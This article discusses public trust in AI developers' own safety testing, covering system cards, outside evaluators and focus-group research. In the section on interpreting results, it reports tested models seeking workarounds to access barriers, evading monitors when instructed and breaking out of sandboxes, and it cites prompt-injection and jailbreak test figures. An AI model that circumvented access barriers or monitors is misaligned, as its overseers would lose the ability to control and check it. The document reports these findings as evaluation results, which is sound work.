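# Public trust in AI companies' own assessments of safety and security

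## What company self-assessment is and what trusting it would mean

Self-assessment is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's own testing of a system and its own judgement that the system is safe and secure enough to release or keep in use. Before releasing a system, staff test it for dangerous abilities, harmful answers and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, then decide whether the results permit a release. Self-assessment matters most at the frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run in-house testing programmes, and much of the testing still took place inside the companies in November 2026, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)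 reports that public knowledge of the technology's risks comes mainly from the same companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

People who have never read a technical report on AI commonly assume that developers test their products, but they also doubt that a company with money at stake will judge its own product fairly. These two attitudes are more compatible than they may seem. Understanding why requires knowing what self-assessment involves and what people can mean by "trust" and "expect" when they talk about it.

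### One model, from the list of risks to the release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a report in which a developer describes its tests of a model and their results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example of company self-assessment because it is detailed, fairly candid about weak spots, and includes a dated log of later corrections.

A company starts a self-assessment by choosing which risks to assess. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a published safety policy that states which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the company issued on 17 November for Astra's successor, shows the abilities that the framework tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's capacity to help build better AI). OpenAI also assesses other subjects,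 which for Astra included conversations about self-harm, users under 18, health advice, factual errors, and alignment, meaning whether the model keeps to what its developers and users intend.

Any such selection leaves gaps. During internal testing, OpenAI's staff noticed that its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) communicated with other agents working for the same user in the same coding environment. The card's measurements of communication between agents do not cover this behaviour, and outsiders know of the omission only because OpenAI mentioned it.

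OpenAI also writes or selects the tests. It built its "Production Benchmarks" from difficult conversations with real users because models scored so well on the older tests that the scores no longer distinguished between them. For the same reason, it retired two older tests of prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a web page or document to divert the model from the user's request. This reason is sensible, but replacing tests interrupts the record of results over time, and OpenAI warns readers against comparing most scores across system cards.

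Two results on prompt injection show how much the choice of test matters. On OpenAI's automated test, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results show progress, but OpenAI's figure counts single queries and Gray Swan's counts repeated attempts. At OpenAI's failure rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time, so harder attacks probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI published both figures, but someone who saw only the internal one would form a more favourable view of the model.

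Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's account, a model at this level needs no step-by-step human direction to discover previously unknown weaknesses in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack through them, provided it has suitable tools and access. Because this threshold is defined in words, somebody has to decide which test scores meet it. OpenAI decides this itself, and also sorts its tests into those that inform a threshold decision and those it lists as "additional informational assessments".

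Anthropic's cards raise the same difficulty. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce a set of biology reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have changed Anthropic's judgment.

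A developer can also change the threshold it assesses its models against. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier system card, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help attackers in general, but the new wording covered only models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. He said Anthropic correctly described the change as a revision in its policy document but presented it as a clarification in the system card.

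Running the tests also involves choices. OpenAI tested much of Astra's behaviour without the safeguards that ordinary users would meet, to see what the model does unaided. It adjusted scores on HealthBench, a public test of health advice, for the length of the answers. It also misconfigured that test, and corrected Astra's scores on 22 September, 19 days after the release. Because HealthBench is public, an outside group with access to the model could in principle have caught the error, but outsiders could not readily catch a similar one in the tests that OpenAI built from its users' conversations or its employees' coding work.

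Outside testers usually join at this stage. OpenAI lists alignment evaluations of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the same institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, together with Frontier Design and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The developer writes the document that includes the testers' findings and decides how much weight to give them.

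A company probably has the most discretion when it interprets its results. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model works in a simulated office and meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether 19% is low enough for release. OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that it had left out controls that might have stopped many of the workarounds. Elsewhere in the card, it reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI weighed the unfavorable results against the favorable ones and released the model.

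A dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a company and outsiders can read the same numbers differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later stated that its own use of another model, Mythos 5.2, did not double the pace of its research. Its central estimate, as Mowshowitz reports it, was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated calculations came out at 2 or more. He called the company's reasoning motivated. Anthropic's statement can be defended as a best guess, since 1.88 is below 2, but the two sides disagree about how sure a developer must be before a threshold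 binds it. A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, to state that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The public sees only the card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes such documents as how a model becomes publicly answerable, even where the evidence most critical to the decision stays inside the company. The developer can also rewrite them. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card in the four weeks after release. One expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish, and another removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". The log lets readers see that something changed, which a silent edit would hide.

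The company also decides whether to release a model and who can use which abilities. OpenAI announced before the launch that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities would go first to a group of testers. Anthropic offers a single model in two versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same split. OpenAI's own staff used Astra under special controls before the public release, so the company had already made one decision about acceptable risk by then.

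### Who does the checking, and what the checks are called

Specialists in product standards classify assessments by who carries them out. An assessment by the maker, such as an AI company's assessment of its own model, is first-party. A customer who tests a product for their own purposes carries out a second-party assessment. Mozilla, for instance, used successive Claude models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results. That is good evidence of how well the models find bugs in Firefox, but Mozilla had no reason to examine much else. A third-party assessment comes from a body that neither built nor uses the system, although the developer may have chosen that body and may be paying it.

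An outside review like METR's at Anthropic changes what people have to take on trust, but does not remove the need for trust. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff, at Anthropic's invitation, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Under the terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. In a response carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could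 help other developers go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Several words for checking turn up in surveys and in laws, often as if they were interchangeable.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust a system to do what its maker claims | A surveyor inspects a house and reports on its condition to the buyer |
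| Audit | A systematic check of records, conduct or a product against set criteria | An outside accountant examines a company's annual accounts |
| Certification | A formal statement, often shown as a mark, that a product, person or company has met stated criteria | An organic label on a carton of milk |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a body is competent to test, audit or certify | A national body confirms that a laboratory is fit to test drinking water |
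| Conformity assessment | The procedure for showing that a product meets legal or technical requirements | A toy maker checks a doll against European safety rules before putting the CE mark on it |

Assurance is the broadest of these terms. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses it for all tools and techniques for dealing with AI risks, and its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* treats assurance as an industry that the government wants to grow. Certification is narrower, and people disagree about whether it requires an outsider. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes a definition under which only an independent body can certify. The difference matters to shoppers, as the toy in the table shows. Makers of many products may assess conformity and apply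 the mark themselves, so a mark on the box can mean either that an outsider inspected the product or that the manufacturer assessed it. Some certificates also cover something about the company, such as its procedures, without any examination of the individual product.

### Safety and security

A system is safe if it causes no harm, and secure if it resists attack, theft and misuse. It can be one without being the other. For example, a car that no thief can start is still unsafe if its brakes are faulty.

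Astra's card covers tests of both safety and security. The safety tests include examining how the model responds to a user who hints at self-harm. The security tests include jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to persuade the model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI also added encryption, another security measure, to protect saved copies of the model from theft. Safety and security overlap when an attack causes the harm, as when a hidden instruction leads an agent to make an unauthorised payment. A company can still be good at one and poor at the other, and people may well be thinking of only one when an interviewer asks whether AI is "safe".

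### What trust in an assessor involves

Survey questions also tend to oversimplify trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, offers a widely used definition. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The three were writing about relations inside organisations, but the last condition fits AI testing closely, since hardly anyone outside OpenAI, for example, can watch its tests.

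In their model, trust comes from beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence in the relevant field. A frontier developer has a strong claim to it, because it knows its AI model better than anyone and has versions, data and computing power that outsiders lack. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. A developer gains commercially by releasing a product sooner and by reporting favourable results, so a person can doubt its goodwill without finding fault with a single test. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. It is harder to maintain when an AI model approaches a threshold and the developer has to choose between honouring the threshold, rewording it, and finding that the model falls just short.

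A person can think a company's engineers are competent but distrust its motives. A question such as "Do you trust AI companies to test their products?" combines the two judgements in one answer. The HealthBench correction could raise or lower trust, since a reader may see the original mistake as a lack of ability or the public correction as a sign of integrity. Better laboratories would do little to reassure someone who doubts a company because of its profit motive, but an assessor with nothing to gain from a good result might do more.

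Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also distinguish trust from the risks people actually take. An office worker may use a chatbot every day because her employer requires it, or because little depends on the answers, and still have no confidence in how its maker tested it. Figures on how many people use AI are therefore weak evidence of trust. The model also includes a general readiness to trust, which varies from person to person and will account for some of what surveys record about AI companies.

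Public trust in an assessor is different from the assessor's trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. People can disbelieve a company that tests with great care, and a worthless certificate can reassure thousands. Surveys and focus groups measure only trust. Evidence of trustworthiness comes from the tests, what they caught and missed, and how the company behaved when the results were unwelcome. If a government raises trust while trustworthiness stays the same, it leaves people more exposed to risk.

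### Three meanings of "expect"

The sentence "the public expects AI companies to test their systems" can mean that people believe companies do this testing, that people think companies ought to do it, or that people would regard a company's own testing as enough.

Restaurant customers usually assume that the kitchen checks whether the meat is fresh, and think that doing so is the kitchen's job. They may also be very glad that a hygiene inspector visits. People can consistently hold the same two views about AI companies. NTIA argues that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. In support, it quotes three advocacy groups (Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC) that want companies to prove their products harmless, as an alternative to relying on the companies' good will. The groups place a strong duty on companies but refuse to accept their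 assurances on trust.

If most respondents say that developers are responsible for testing, a company could cite the figure as support for leaving the matter to developers, when respondents may only have meant that developers should do the work and pay for it. An assumption that testing takes place can also be mistaken for contentment, though some of the people who hold it may believe that a regulator already requires the tests. Readers have to check whether each study measured assumption, duty or acceptance, which usually depends on the wording of the question. "Do companies test their AI before release?" measures an assumption. "Who should test it?" measures duty, and if respondents may pick only one answer, it also forces a choice between testers whom many would rather combine. To measure acceptance, a researcher has to ask whether people would rely on a product that only its maker had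 checked.

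## Focus groups on who should check AI and what a certificate means

*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study of 35 people in the UK, comes closest to directly testing whether people would rely on an AI product that only its maker had checked. The research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy carried it out for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team within DSIT. The report is dated March 2024, and DSIT published it that November as an annex to its own account of the assurance market.

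The unit wanted to know which assurance terms ordinary people would understand, because British organisations used them inconsistently and usage abroad differed again. Participants had opinions about the words, but for many terms they also wanted to know who would do the checking.

Each participant joined two 90-minute online groups, a week apart, and the agency ran six groups in each round. In the first round, people discussed AI in general, why they trusted other products and services, and their first reactions to the idea of assurance. In the second, they considered particular terms in connection with four uses of AI, then discussed certification. The agency classed the perceived risk as low for unlocking a phone by facial recognition, medium for designing lesson plans and for personalised healthcare, and high for driverless cars.

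The agency recruited 19 women and 16 men from across the social grades, and aimed for varying levels of digital confidence, trust in organisations and willingness to share personal data. All the participants knew something about AI from the media, friends or chatbots in apps, but only a handful had knowingly used a generative tool such as ChatGPT.

### Why people assumed that somebody had tested the product

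None of the participants had heard the phrase "AI assurance", so they guessed what it might involve from checks they knew about in other fields. They supposed that developers test an AI system under controlled conditions before releasing it to the public, because cars go through safety tests. They also supposed that somebody would inspect AI products, much as Ofsted inspects schools in England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms, but they couldn't say who the inspectors would be or what they would look at. The UK has no general inspectorate for AI, so this second comparison was misleading.

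The comparisons came out when a moderator asked about assurance. In ordinary life, according to Thinks Insight & Strategy, people rarely get as far as asking whether a product works or is safe before they use it. They have neither the time nor the motivation, and go by a few shortcuts:

- They trust a large or well-known brand.
- They notice whether friends and family use the product, and whether it has served them well.
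- They judge by appearance, such as clear language and sharp images on a website.
- They look for a mark, such as the padlock in a web browser or the FCA's name on a financial product.
- They prefer companies with a strong presence in the UK or the European Union, because they know that laws and standards apply there.

Some of these shortcuts are better evidence of testing than others. A company that sells in the UK or the EU must obey product laws there, so its location is some evidence. A company with a famous brand has a reputation to protect, so it has reason to catch embarrassing faults, but less reason to look for harms that customers would never trace back to it. A friend's recommendation is good evidence that the product worked for the friend, but not that it is free of rare failures or security holes. A polished website is evidence of very little, and the padlock only means that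 the connection is encrypted.

People can therefore be sure that a product has been tested without having any evidence about the tests. Facial recognition was the clearest case. Participants were at ease with it because well-known companies such as Apple already put it in their phones, and they assumed that such a widely used feature must have passed some kind of check. Some found talk of "compliance" and "conformity" too technical and preferred to assume that the phone complied. DG Cities' *Lost in translation?* reports on a companion study, for the same government unit, of people who buy and use AI products. It warns of an obvious conflict, since trust in AI currently grows out of contact with the same tools that compete for people's attention.

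All participants thought that safety assurance for AI should be mandatory, but they had little interest in the details of testing. They assumed that testing took place and were content to leave the particulars to someone else. Similarly, they knew that financial firms answer to a regulator and didn't mind having no clear idea how it judges them.

Their confidence was also less settled than it looked. When the discussion turned from products to the industry, participants described AI as a "Wild West", developing quickly with hardly any governance. Some doubted that assurance could do much good, since it would always be catching up. It's odd to believe both that somebody inspects AI products and that nobody controls the industry, but the two beliefs most likely come up on different occasions. People choose a phone or an app by habit, assuming that shops don't sell untested goods, while a question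 about the AI industry reminds them of what they have heard in the news. If so, the assumption that testing happens could weaken quite fast once people have a reason to think about it.

### Why the maker should not be the only judge

Participants did not believe that developers were in a position to evaluate their own products. They reasoned that companies work for profit and so have an interest in clearing a product for public use. One woman, whom the agency classed as a less confident digital user, asked for "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff".

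This is an objection to the developer's motives. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, it concerns benevolence and integrity rather than ability. Participants did care about ability, but they raised it as a requirement for the outside assessor, who they thought should have real technical expertise in AI and nothing to gain from the result.

Thinks Insight & Strategy state the objection in a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that developers are in no position to evaluate their own products. The weaker is that developers should not be the only organisations to review them, and that assurance would be untrustworthy if it came only from a developer. The difference matters a good deal for policy, because a company's own test results would count for nothing under the stronger version, while under the weaker one its tests are a normal part of the process and an outsider checks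 or adds to them. The weaker version fits the rest of the evidence better. Participants liked to think that the AI they used had gone through several rounds of testing, and they assumed that companies do some testing to improve their products, but they objected to the company's judgement being final.

It is harder to tell what participants meant by "independent". For personalised healthcare, they preferred checks by a well-known or trusted body, such as the British Medical Association or the National Health Service (NHS). Neither is clearly disinterested. The NHS would buy and use the product, so its assessment would be second-party, and it might have its own reasons to want the product approved, such as saving money. The British Medical Association is the doctors' trade union and has a stake in whether software takes over doctors' work. Both have a familiar name and no share in an AI developer's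 profits. Participants seem to have used a version of the brand shortcut here, and to have been thinking more about the developer's conflict of interest than about conflicts of interest in general.

Some focus group participants thought the government had a clear role in certification, but others doubted that it was competent to take part.

Based on these findings, the agency advised anyone communicating about assurance to promote the "who" before the "what", since the public cares at least as much about the organisation as about the process. That seems to describe these 35 people accurately, but the advice carries a risk. People who go by the name on a certificate will find a weak test as reassuring as a strong one if the same respected body stands behind both. The unit said it wanted to enable "justified" trust, which requires more than a respected name.

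### What the words conveyed

The agency rated most of the terms it tested as high, medium or low by how much they reassured participants. It rated three terms about certification, marked in the table, by how well people understood them instead.

| Term | Rating | How participants took it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | High | Clear and concrete, like seat belts and airbags |
| Risk assessment | High | Familiar from work, though they asked which risks and who would assess them |
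| Validation | High | An official check by someone independent |
| Legally compliant | High | The law applies and offers help if things go wrong |
| Performance testing | Medium | Makes the product run better, mostly for the company's sake |
| Impact assessment | Medium | Shows whether the product works, and its creators probably do it |
| Audit | Medium | Thorough and regular, but without saying how or by whom |
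| Formal verification | Low | Jargon that leaves the check unexplained |
| Conformity assessment | Low | Jargon, and unclear what the AI should conform to |
| Compliance audit | Low | Vague and technical |
| Bias audit | Low | An odd pairing of words |
| Bias | Low | A familiar word, but hard to see how anyone could measure it in AI |
| Discrimination | Low | Understood by all, with the same doubt about measuring it |
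| Trusted third party | Low | Could be an independent body or just another business |
| Certified | High (understanding) | An official body has checked it against criteria and approved it |
| Certification scheme | High (understanding) | The checks that something must pass to be certified |
| Accreditation | Medium (understanding) | Much the same as "certified" to a handful, vague to others |

Plain words did better than technical ones. But people found some terms only moderately reassuring, even though they understood them well enough, because of what the words implied about the checker.

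Participants knew the phrase "performance testing" from other products and easily applied it to AI. They thought of it as something companies do to improve what they sell, and pointed out that a company's interests don't necessarily match the public's. They also saw that better performance is different from safety, since this testing might make an AI system faster or more powerful without protecting anybody from it. That is a fair criticism of many of the scores that developers publish, and these participants made it without any technical knowledge.

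The term "impact assessment" caused a similar problem for a different reason. Specialists use it for a study of how a system is likely to affect people. Participants, many of whom had come across the term at work, took "impact" to mean how well the program performed. They therefore pictured a kind of product test, which they assumed the creators would carry out.

Participants, by contrast, liked "validation" because they thought it meant independence. But they got that idea from the explanation on the screen, which mentioned an independent check. The word doesn't ordinarily imply independence, and a developer can validate its own software without an outsider. The high rating is therefore better evidence that people want independence than that they respond to the word "validation". It also suggests that a company could easily mislead people by accident if it reported that its model had "passed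 validation" to readers who had learned to expect an outside check.

The term "trusted third party" refers most directly to an outsider, but it reassured people very little. They couldn't tell whether it meant an independent body or a business, or who trusted it. One man said it sounded external but "a bit wishy-washy". The suspicion was reasonable, since the phrase leaves out who picked the third party and who is paying it.

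Participants also misunderstood "governance", often taking it to mean outside control such as legislation, when it referred to a company's internal arrangements. Someone who makes this mistake could read about a developer's "AI governance framework" and believe that a law is in force.

The ratings depend partly on the examples that went with them. Participants discussed the safety terms in relation to driverless cars and the fairness terms in relation to lesson plans. Some thought "formal verification" was pointless because every car needs verifying anyway. In the fairness discussions, people were preoccupied with whether AI should design lessons at all, so "bias audit" may have scored badly because of the lesson-plan example as well as the wording. The agency didn't test every term with every use, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of the example.

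Fairness was also the one area where it was unclear whether an outside assessor would have helped. Many participants wondered how people with their own prejudices could judge whether a machine is free of them, and noted that people disagree about what is fair. That doubt applies to an independent assessor as much as to a developer. Most participants didn't think of bias as a risk of AI, though some from ethnic minority backgrounds and some who were confident about how AI works did.

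### A certified product, a certified professional and a certified company

Participants liked the idea of certification. It reminded them of the FCA's mark on financial products and the British Lion mark on eggs, and it would save them from researching products themselves. Knowing that a product had a certificate was enough for most of them, according to Thinks Insight & Strategy. Participants expected certificates to help AI become a normal part of life over time, but some worried that the standards would fall behind the technology.

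The agency then asked about three kinds of certificate, worded as "a certified product", "an AI product developed by a certified AI professional" and "an AI product developed by a certified AI company". People cared more about who issued the certificate than about which kind it was. They weren't always sure how the three kinds would differ in practice, but still reacted to them quite differently.

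Participants found the phrase "certified product" the clearest. They took it to mean that somebody had officially checked the product they were about to use, which is what most people want to know. Some still asked who had done the checking, and whether the checkers had the expertise and independence to do it properly.

Participants disagreed about the certified professional. A few knew about chartered status in fields such as engineering, and took the certificate to mean that an expert had built the product. Others distrusted an individual's motives and wanted to see the word "independence". One woman found the certificate a bit reassuring because the person would have more knowledge, but noticed that there was still no separate body. She had a point, because a chartered engineer who works for an AI developer has proved her competence to an outside institution but is still paid by the company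 whose product she is judging.

Participants liked the certified company least. They assumed that the developer would carry out the checks and would put profit ahead of thorough work on safety and security, and a certificate for the company did not change their minds.

Participants were right that a certified company still tests each new model itself and decides whether the results are good enough. Arguably they misread the phrase, because a certificate normally comes from an outside body, which might have spent weeks examining the company's procedures, training and records. But the certificate is evidence that the company knows how to run a proper assessment, and participants doubted whether it would want an honest one. If nobody else examines its products, a certified company is in effect assessing itself, and participants rejected that. Their response is therefore the study's best evidence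 on acceptance, as distinct from assumption or duty, though they were only reacting to a phrase and did not have to choose between real products at real prices.

A minority viewed the company more favorably, thinking it might be better than a lone professional at preventing mistakes because a team of experts would be working on the product. One woman said "company" suggests that more people are involved, which she found reassuring. Colleagues do catch each other's errors, so this is a sensible argument about ability. It's weaker as an argument about motive, because everyone on the team has the same employer. The minority were comparing a company with an individual, and the agency doesn't report that they preferred a certified company to a certified product.

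Participants used brand as one shortcut for deciding what to trust. One man said that if he bought a phone from Apple, the question of whether he could trust it wouldn't cross his mind. Yet the groups thought poorly of a company vouching for its own AI. This may be partly because people come to trust a brand over years of using its products, whereas "a certified AI company" has no name and no history. The study didn't include a version of the phrase with a real company's name. Some participants might well have accepted from Apple what they refused from an unnamed developer, and a company with a strong brand might not face much of the distrust that the groups expressed.

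### Uses for which no certificate was enough

Certificates made the least difference for the lowest-risk and highest-risk uses of AI. Participants already trusted facial recognition on their phones without knowing how its makers had tested it, so a certificate added little. They understood the tests for driverless cars better than those for any other use, but were still unconvinced. Many of the less digitally confident said they wouldn't trust a driverless car even if it had a certificate, and people who were comfortable with technology had doubts too. One man could imagine a glitch stranding him on the motorway. Others asked how safe a car would have to be to count as safe.

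Some participants would be persuaded by seeing the cars in wide use with a good record. This is prudent for an individual, and it uses the best evidence available, how the cars behave on real roads. But not everyone can wait, because someone has to ride in the cars first. If the public relies on proof from use, the earliest passengers and the pedestrians around them become part of the test.

In healthcare and education, some of participants' doubts were about whether AI should be used at all. They disliked the loss of human contact and preferred AI that assists a doctor to AI that replaces one. Testing can't resolve these doubts, because people might not want a system even if it worked perfectly. ai@cam heard similar views in November 2025 from 95 Cambridgeshire residents, who wanted AI in local government to support human staff and leave them more time for empathy and judgement.

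Some participants also said they wouldn't trust a teacher who used a certified AI product, because teachers don't have time to look into it properly themselves. A certificate covers only the product as the certifier saw it, and a pupil can still be harmed if a busy teacher relies on the product for something it was never meant to do.

Certificates may help most with products that worry people a little, but the study offers too little evidence to confirm this. Its two medium-risk uses were lesson plans and healthcare, and in both, debate about whether AI should be used at all displaced much of the discussion about assurance.

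### How far the views of 35 people reach

Groups of this size can show how people reason, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people reason that way. Thinks Insight & Strategy write of "most", "some" and "a handful" of participants and rarely give a count. All the participants lived in the UK, 14 of the 35 in the north of England, and they drew on British institutions such as Ofsted and the Lion mark. People in a country with weaker or less respected regulators might reason differently.

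The discussion also shaped what participants said. The agency warns that requests for more detail about particular checks came only after long discussion, from people who already used facial recognition or Amazon's Alexa without asking for such detail. It doesn't apply the same warning to the demand for an independent assessor, but that demand also calls for some caution, because a person who has spent three hours talking about assurance will probably think harder about a developer's motives than someone installing an app. The groups are evidence of what people want when they stop to consider the matter, but not evidence that people look for an independent certificate before installing an app.

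The sponsor, DSIT, also had an interest in the subject. It wants the assurance industry to grow, and the finding that certificates reassure people helps that industry. But the agency also reported that certificates fail to reassure people about the riskiest uses, which is less helpful to the industry, so there is no sign that the agency slanted its results.

The age of the findings probably limits them more. The agency finished its work before AI agents were in wide use, and it didn't ask about general-purpose chatbots. Each of its four examples was a product with one job. It isn't clear which of the old comparisons people would use for an agent that can read someone's email, spend money and run software. Car safety tests might seem less apt for something whose tasks change from day to day.

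### Interviews and groups from 2025 and 2026

Thinks Insight & Strategy's earlier study, *Public perceptions of foundation models* (2023), provides a baseline for public opinion. Six groups of about seven people met online in May and June 2023 to discuss the large models that underlie tools like ChatGPT. They worried most about accuracy. They wanted people to review the output and answer for decisions, and one participant was happy with the technology as long as it was "tried and tested as much as it can be". The remark does not specify who should do the testing.

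By 2026 the question of who should check AI had become more pointed. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) describes five online focus groups with 48 participants, which Stone moderated between 13 and 17 April. Four of the groups were made up of people who shared an outlook on AI, from alarmed to hopeful, and the fifth consisted of women in closely fought seats who were thinking of leaving the Labour Party. The groups were more about power than products, and the shared part of their agenda covered attitudes to AI, the state of the country and a campaign message about copyright, but not certificates.

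They agreed with the 2024 participants about motives and went further. In every group, people returned unprompted to the belief that AI would enrich those who already had money. They also suspected that companies had helped write the rules. An NHS clinician said that the tech industry had written Labour's position on AI. A civil servant described advisory bodies full of frontier developers' current and former staff, alongside think tanks that those developers fund.

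If people believe this, it complicates the request for an assessor who is both expert and independent. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. The 2024 participants wanted both qualities and didn't discuss whether they might conflict. The civil servant's complaint suggests that they do, at least for people who follow the subject closely. An assessor staffed by former employees of OpenAI or Anthropic would have plenty of expertise, but such people might see it as captured by the industry from the start.

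Stone also found that nobody in the five groups could name a person they trusted on AI. One man said there was "no Brian Cox for AI", meaning the physicist who presents science on British television. On other subjects, too, people who can't judge the substance look for a name they know, but in AI the participants couldn't find one outside the companies. This may also help to explain why the 2024 participants turned to the NHS and the British Medical Association, which they knew from other parts of life.

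A general practitioner in Bristol said one of her trainees had run a patient's blood results through ChatGPT without asking anyone. She asked whether the trainee, the supervisor, the consultant, OpenAI or the hospital trust would be blamed if the trainee had acted on a wrong answer. No certificate would settle that question. An NHS data analyst added that the people who sign contracts for such tools don't always understand them, which is similar to the worry about the busy teacher. Both comments are reasons not to leave the checks to the customer.

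Stone classified his participants by whether they thought institutions would ever act on AI. Thirteen believed that action was possible and worth demanding, nine had given up on it, and 26 expressed both views during a session. The numbers are uncertain because only one researcher did the sorting, and he had chosen the participants to represent particular outlooks. Still, the size of the mixed group suggests that setting up an official assessor might not be enough to win trust. Stone's report also advises politicians and campaigners on how to win support for regulation, so his interpretation deserves more caution than the remarks he quotes.

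Also in April 2026, the polling company YouGov had an AI interviewer ask members of its UK panel what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, and follow up on their answers. There were 1,263 conversations of up to 12 questions each, and software helped to sort the results into 14 themes. Of the interviewees, 27% talked about who controls AI and how to govern it. A man in Scotland compared AI to nuclear weapons and wanted it controlled by government or by an independent non-profit under strict regulation. YouGov concluded that people want stronger proof and stricter oversight before they trust AI more fully.

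None of the 14 themes concerns testing or certification, even though the opening question let people raise whatever they liked. This fits the finding that people seldom think about checks until someone asks. Some people may still have mentioned them, since a remark about testing could have been grouped under reliability, oversight or safety. Everyone in the sample had also agreed to be interviewed by an AI, which probably kept out some of the people who distrust the technology most.

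The objection to developers judging their own AI appears most clearly in Australian focus groups. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), prepared for the SafeAI campaign, combines groups from August 2025, May 2026 and June 2026. The 2025 groups met online, with men and women in separate sessions, and Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) specifies that recruiters looked for people with positive, cautious and concerned attitudes. Across the research, participants thought the industry had too great a conflict of interest to regulate itself. A man in Perth said companies had vested interests and would lead regulation whichever way they wanted. A woman in Sydney had little trust in government but thought she would trust corporations even less. A woman in Perth feared that the government would be too slow but saw nobody else who could regulate the industry.

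The Australian groups were discussing who should make the rules, not who should run the tests. A person could want the government to regulate AI and still be satisfied with rules under which each company tests its own models and reports the results. The groups did support giving independent experts a say in the rules, and some favoured an independent expert body when discussing data centres. That is closer to the British demand for an outside assessor, but not quite the same.

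In May 2026, Talbot Mills Research showed 34 participants a list of eight areas and asked them to pick the three where action would most increase their trust in AI. Data privacy and misuse came first. The list also included scams, the labelling of AI-generated content, cyber security and workplace surveillance. It didn't include testing by an outside body, so the result doesn't show how much participants valued that.

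There is still a gap in the evidence on who people think should check AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought together 503 people in India and the United States in November 2025. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part alongside Meta. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes the method as deliberative polling, which explores a subject in more depth than an ordinary survey. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, and neither covers who should check an agent before its maker releases it.

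## Surveys on who should test AI systems

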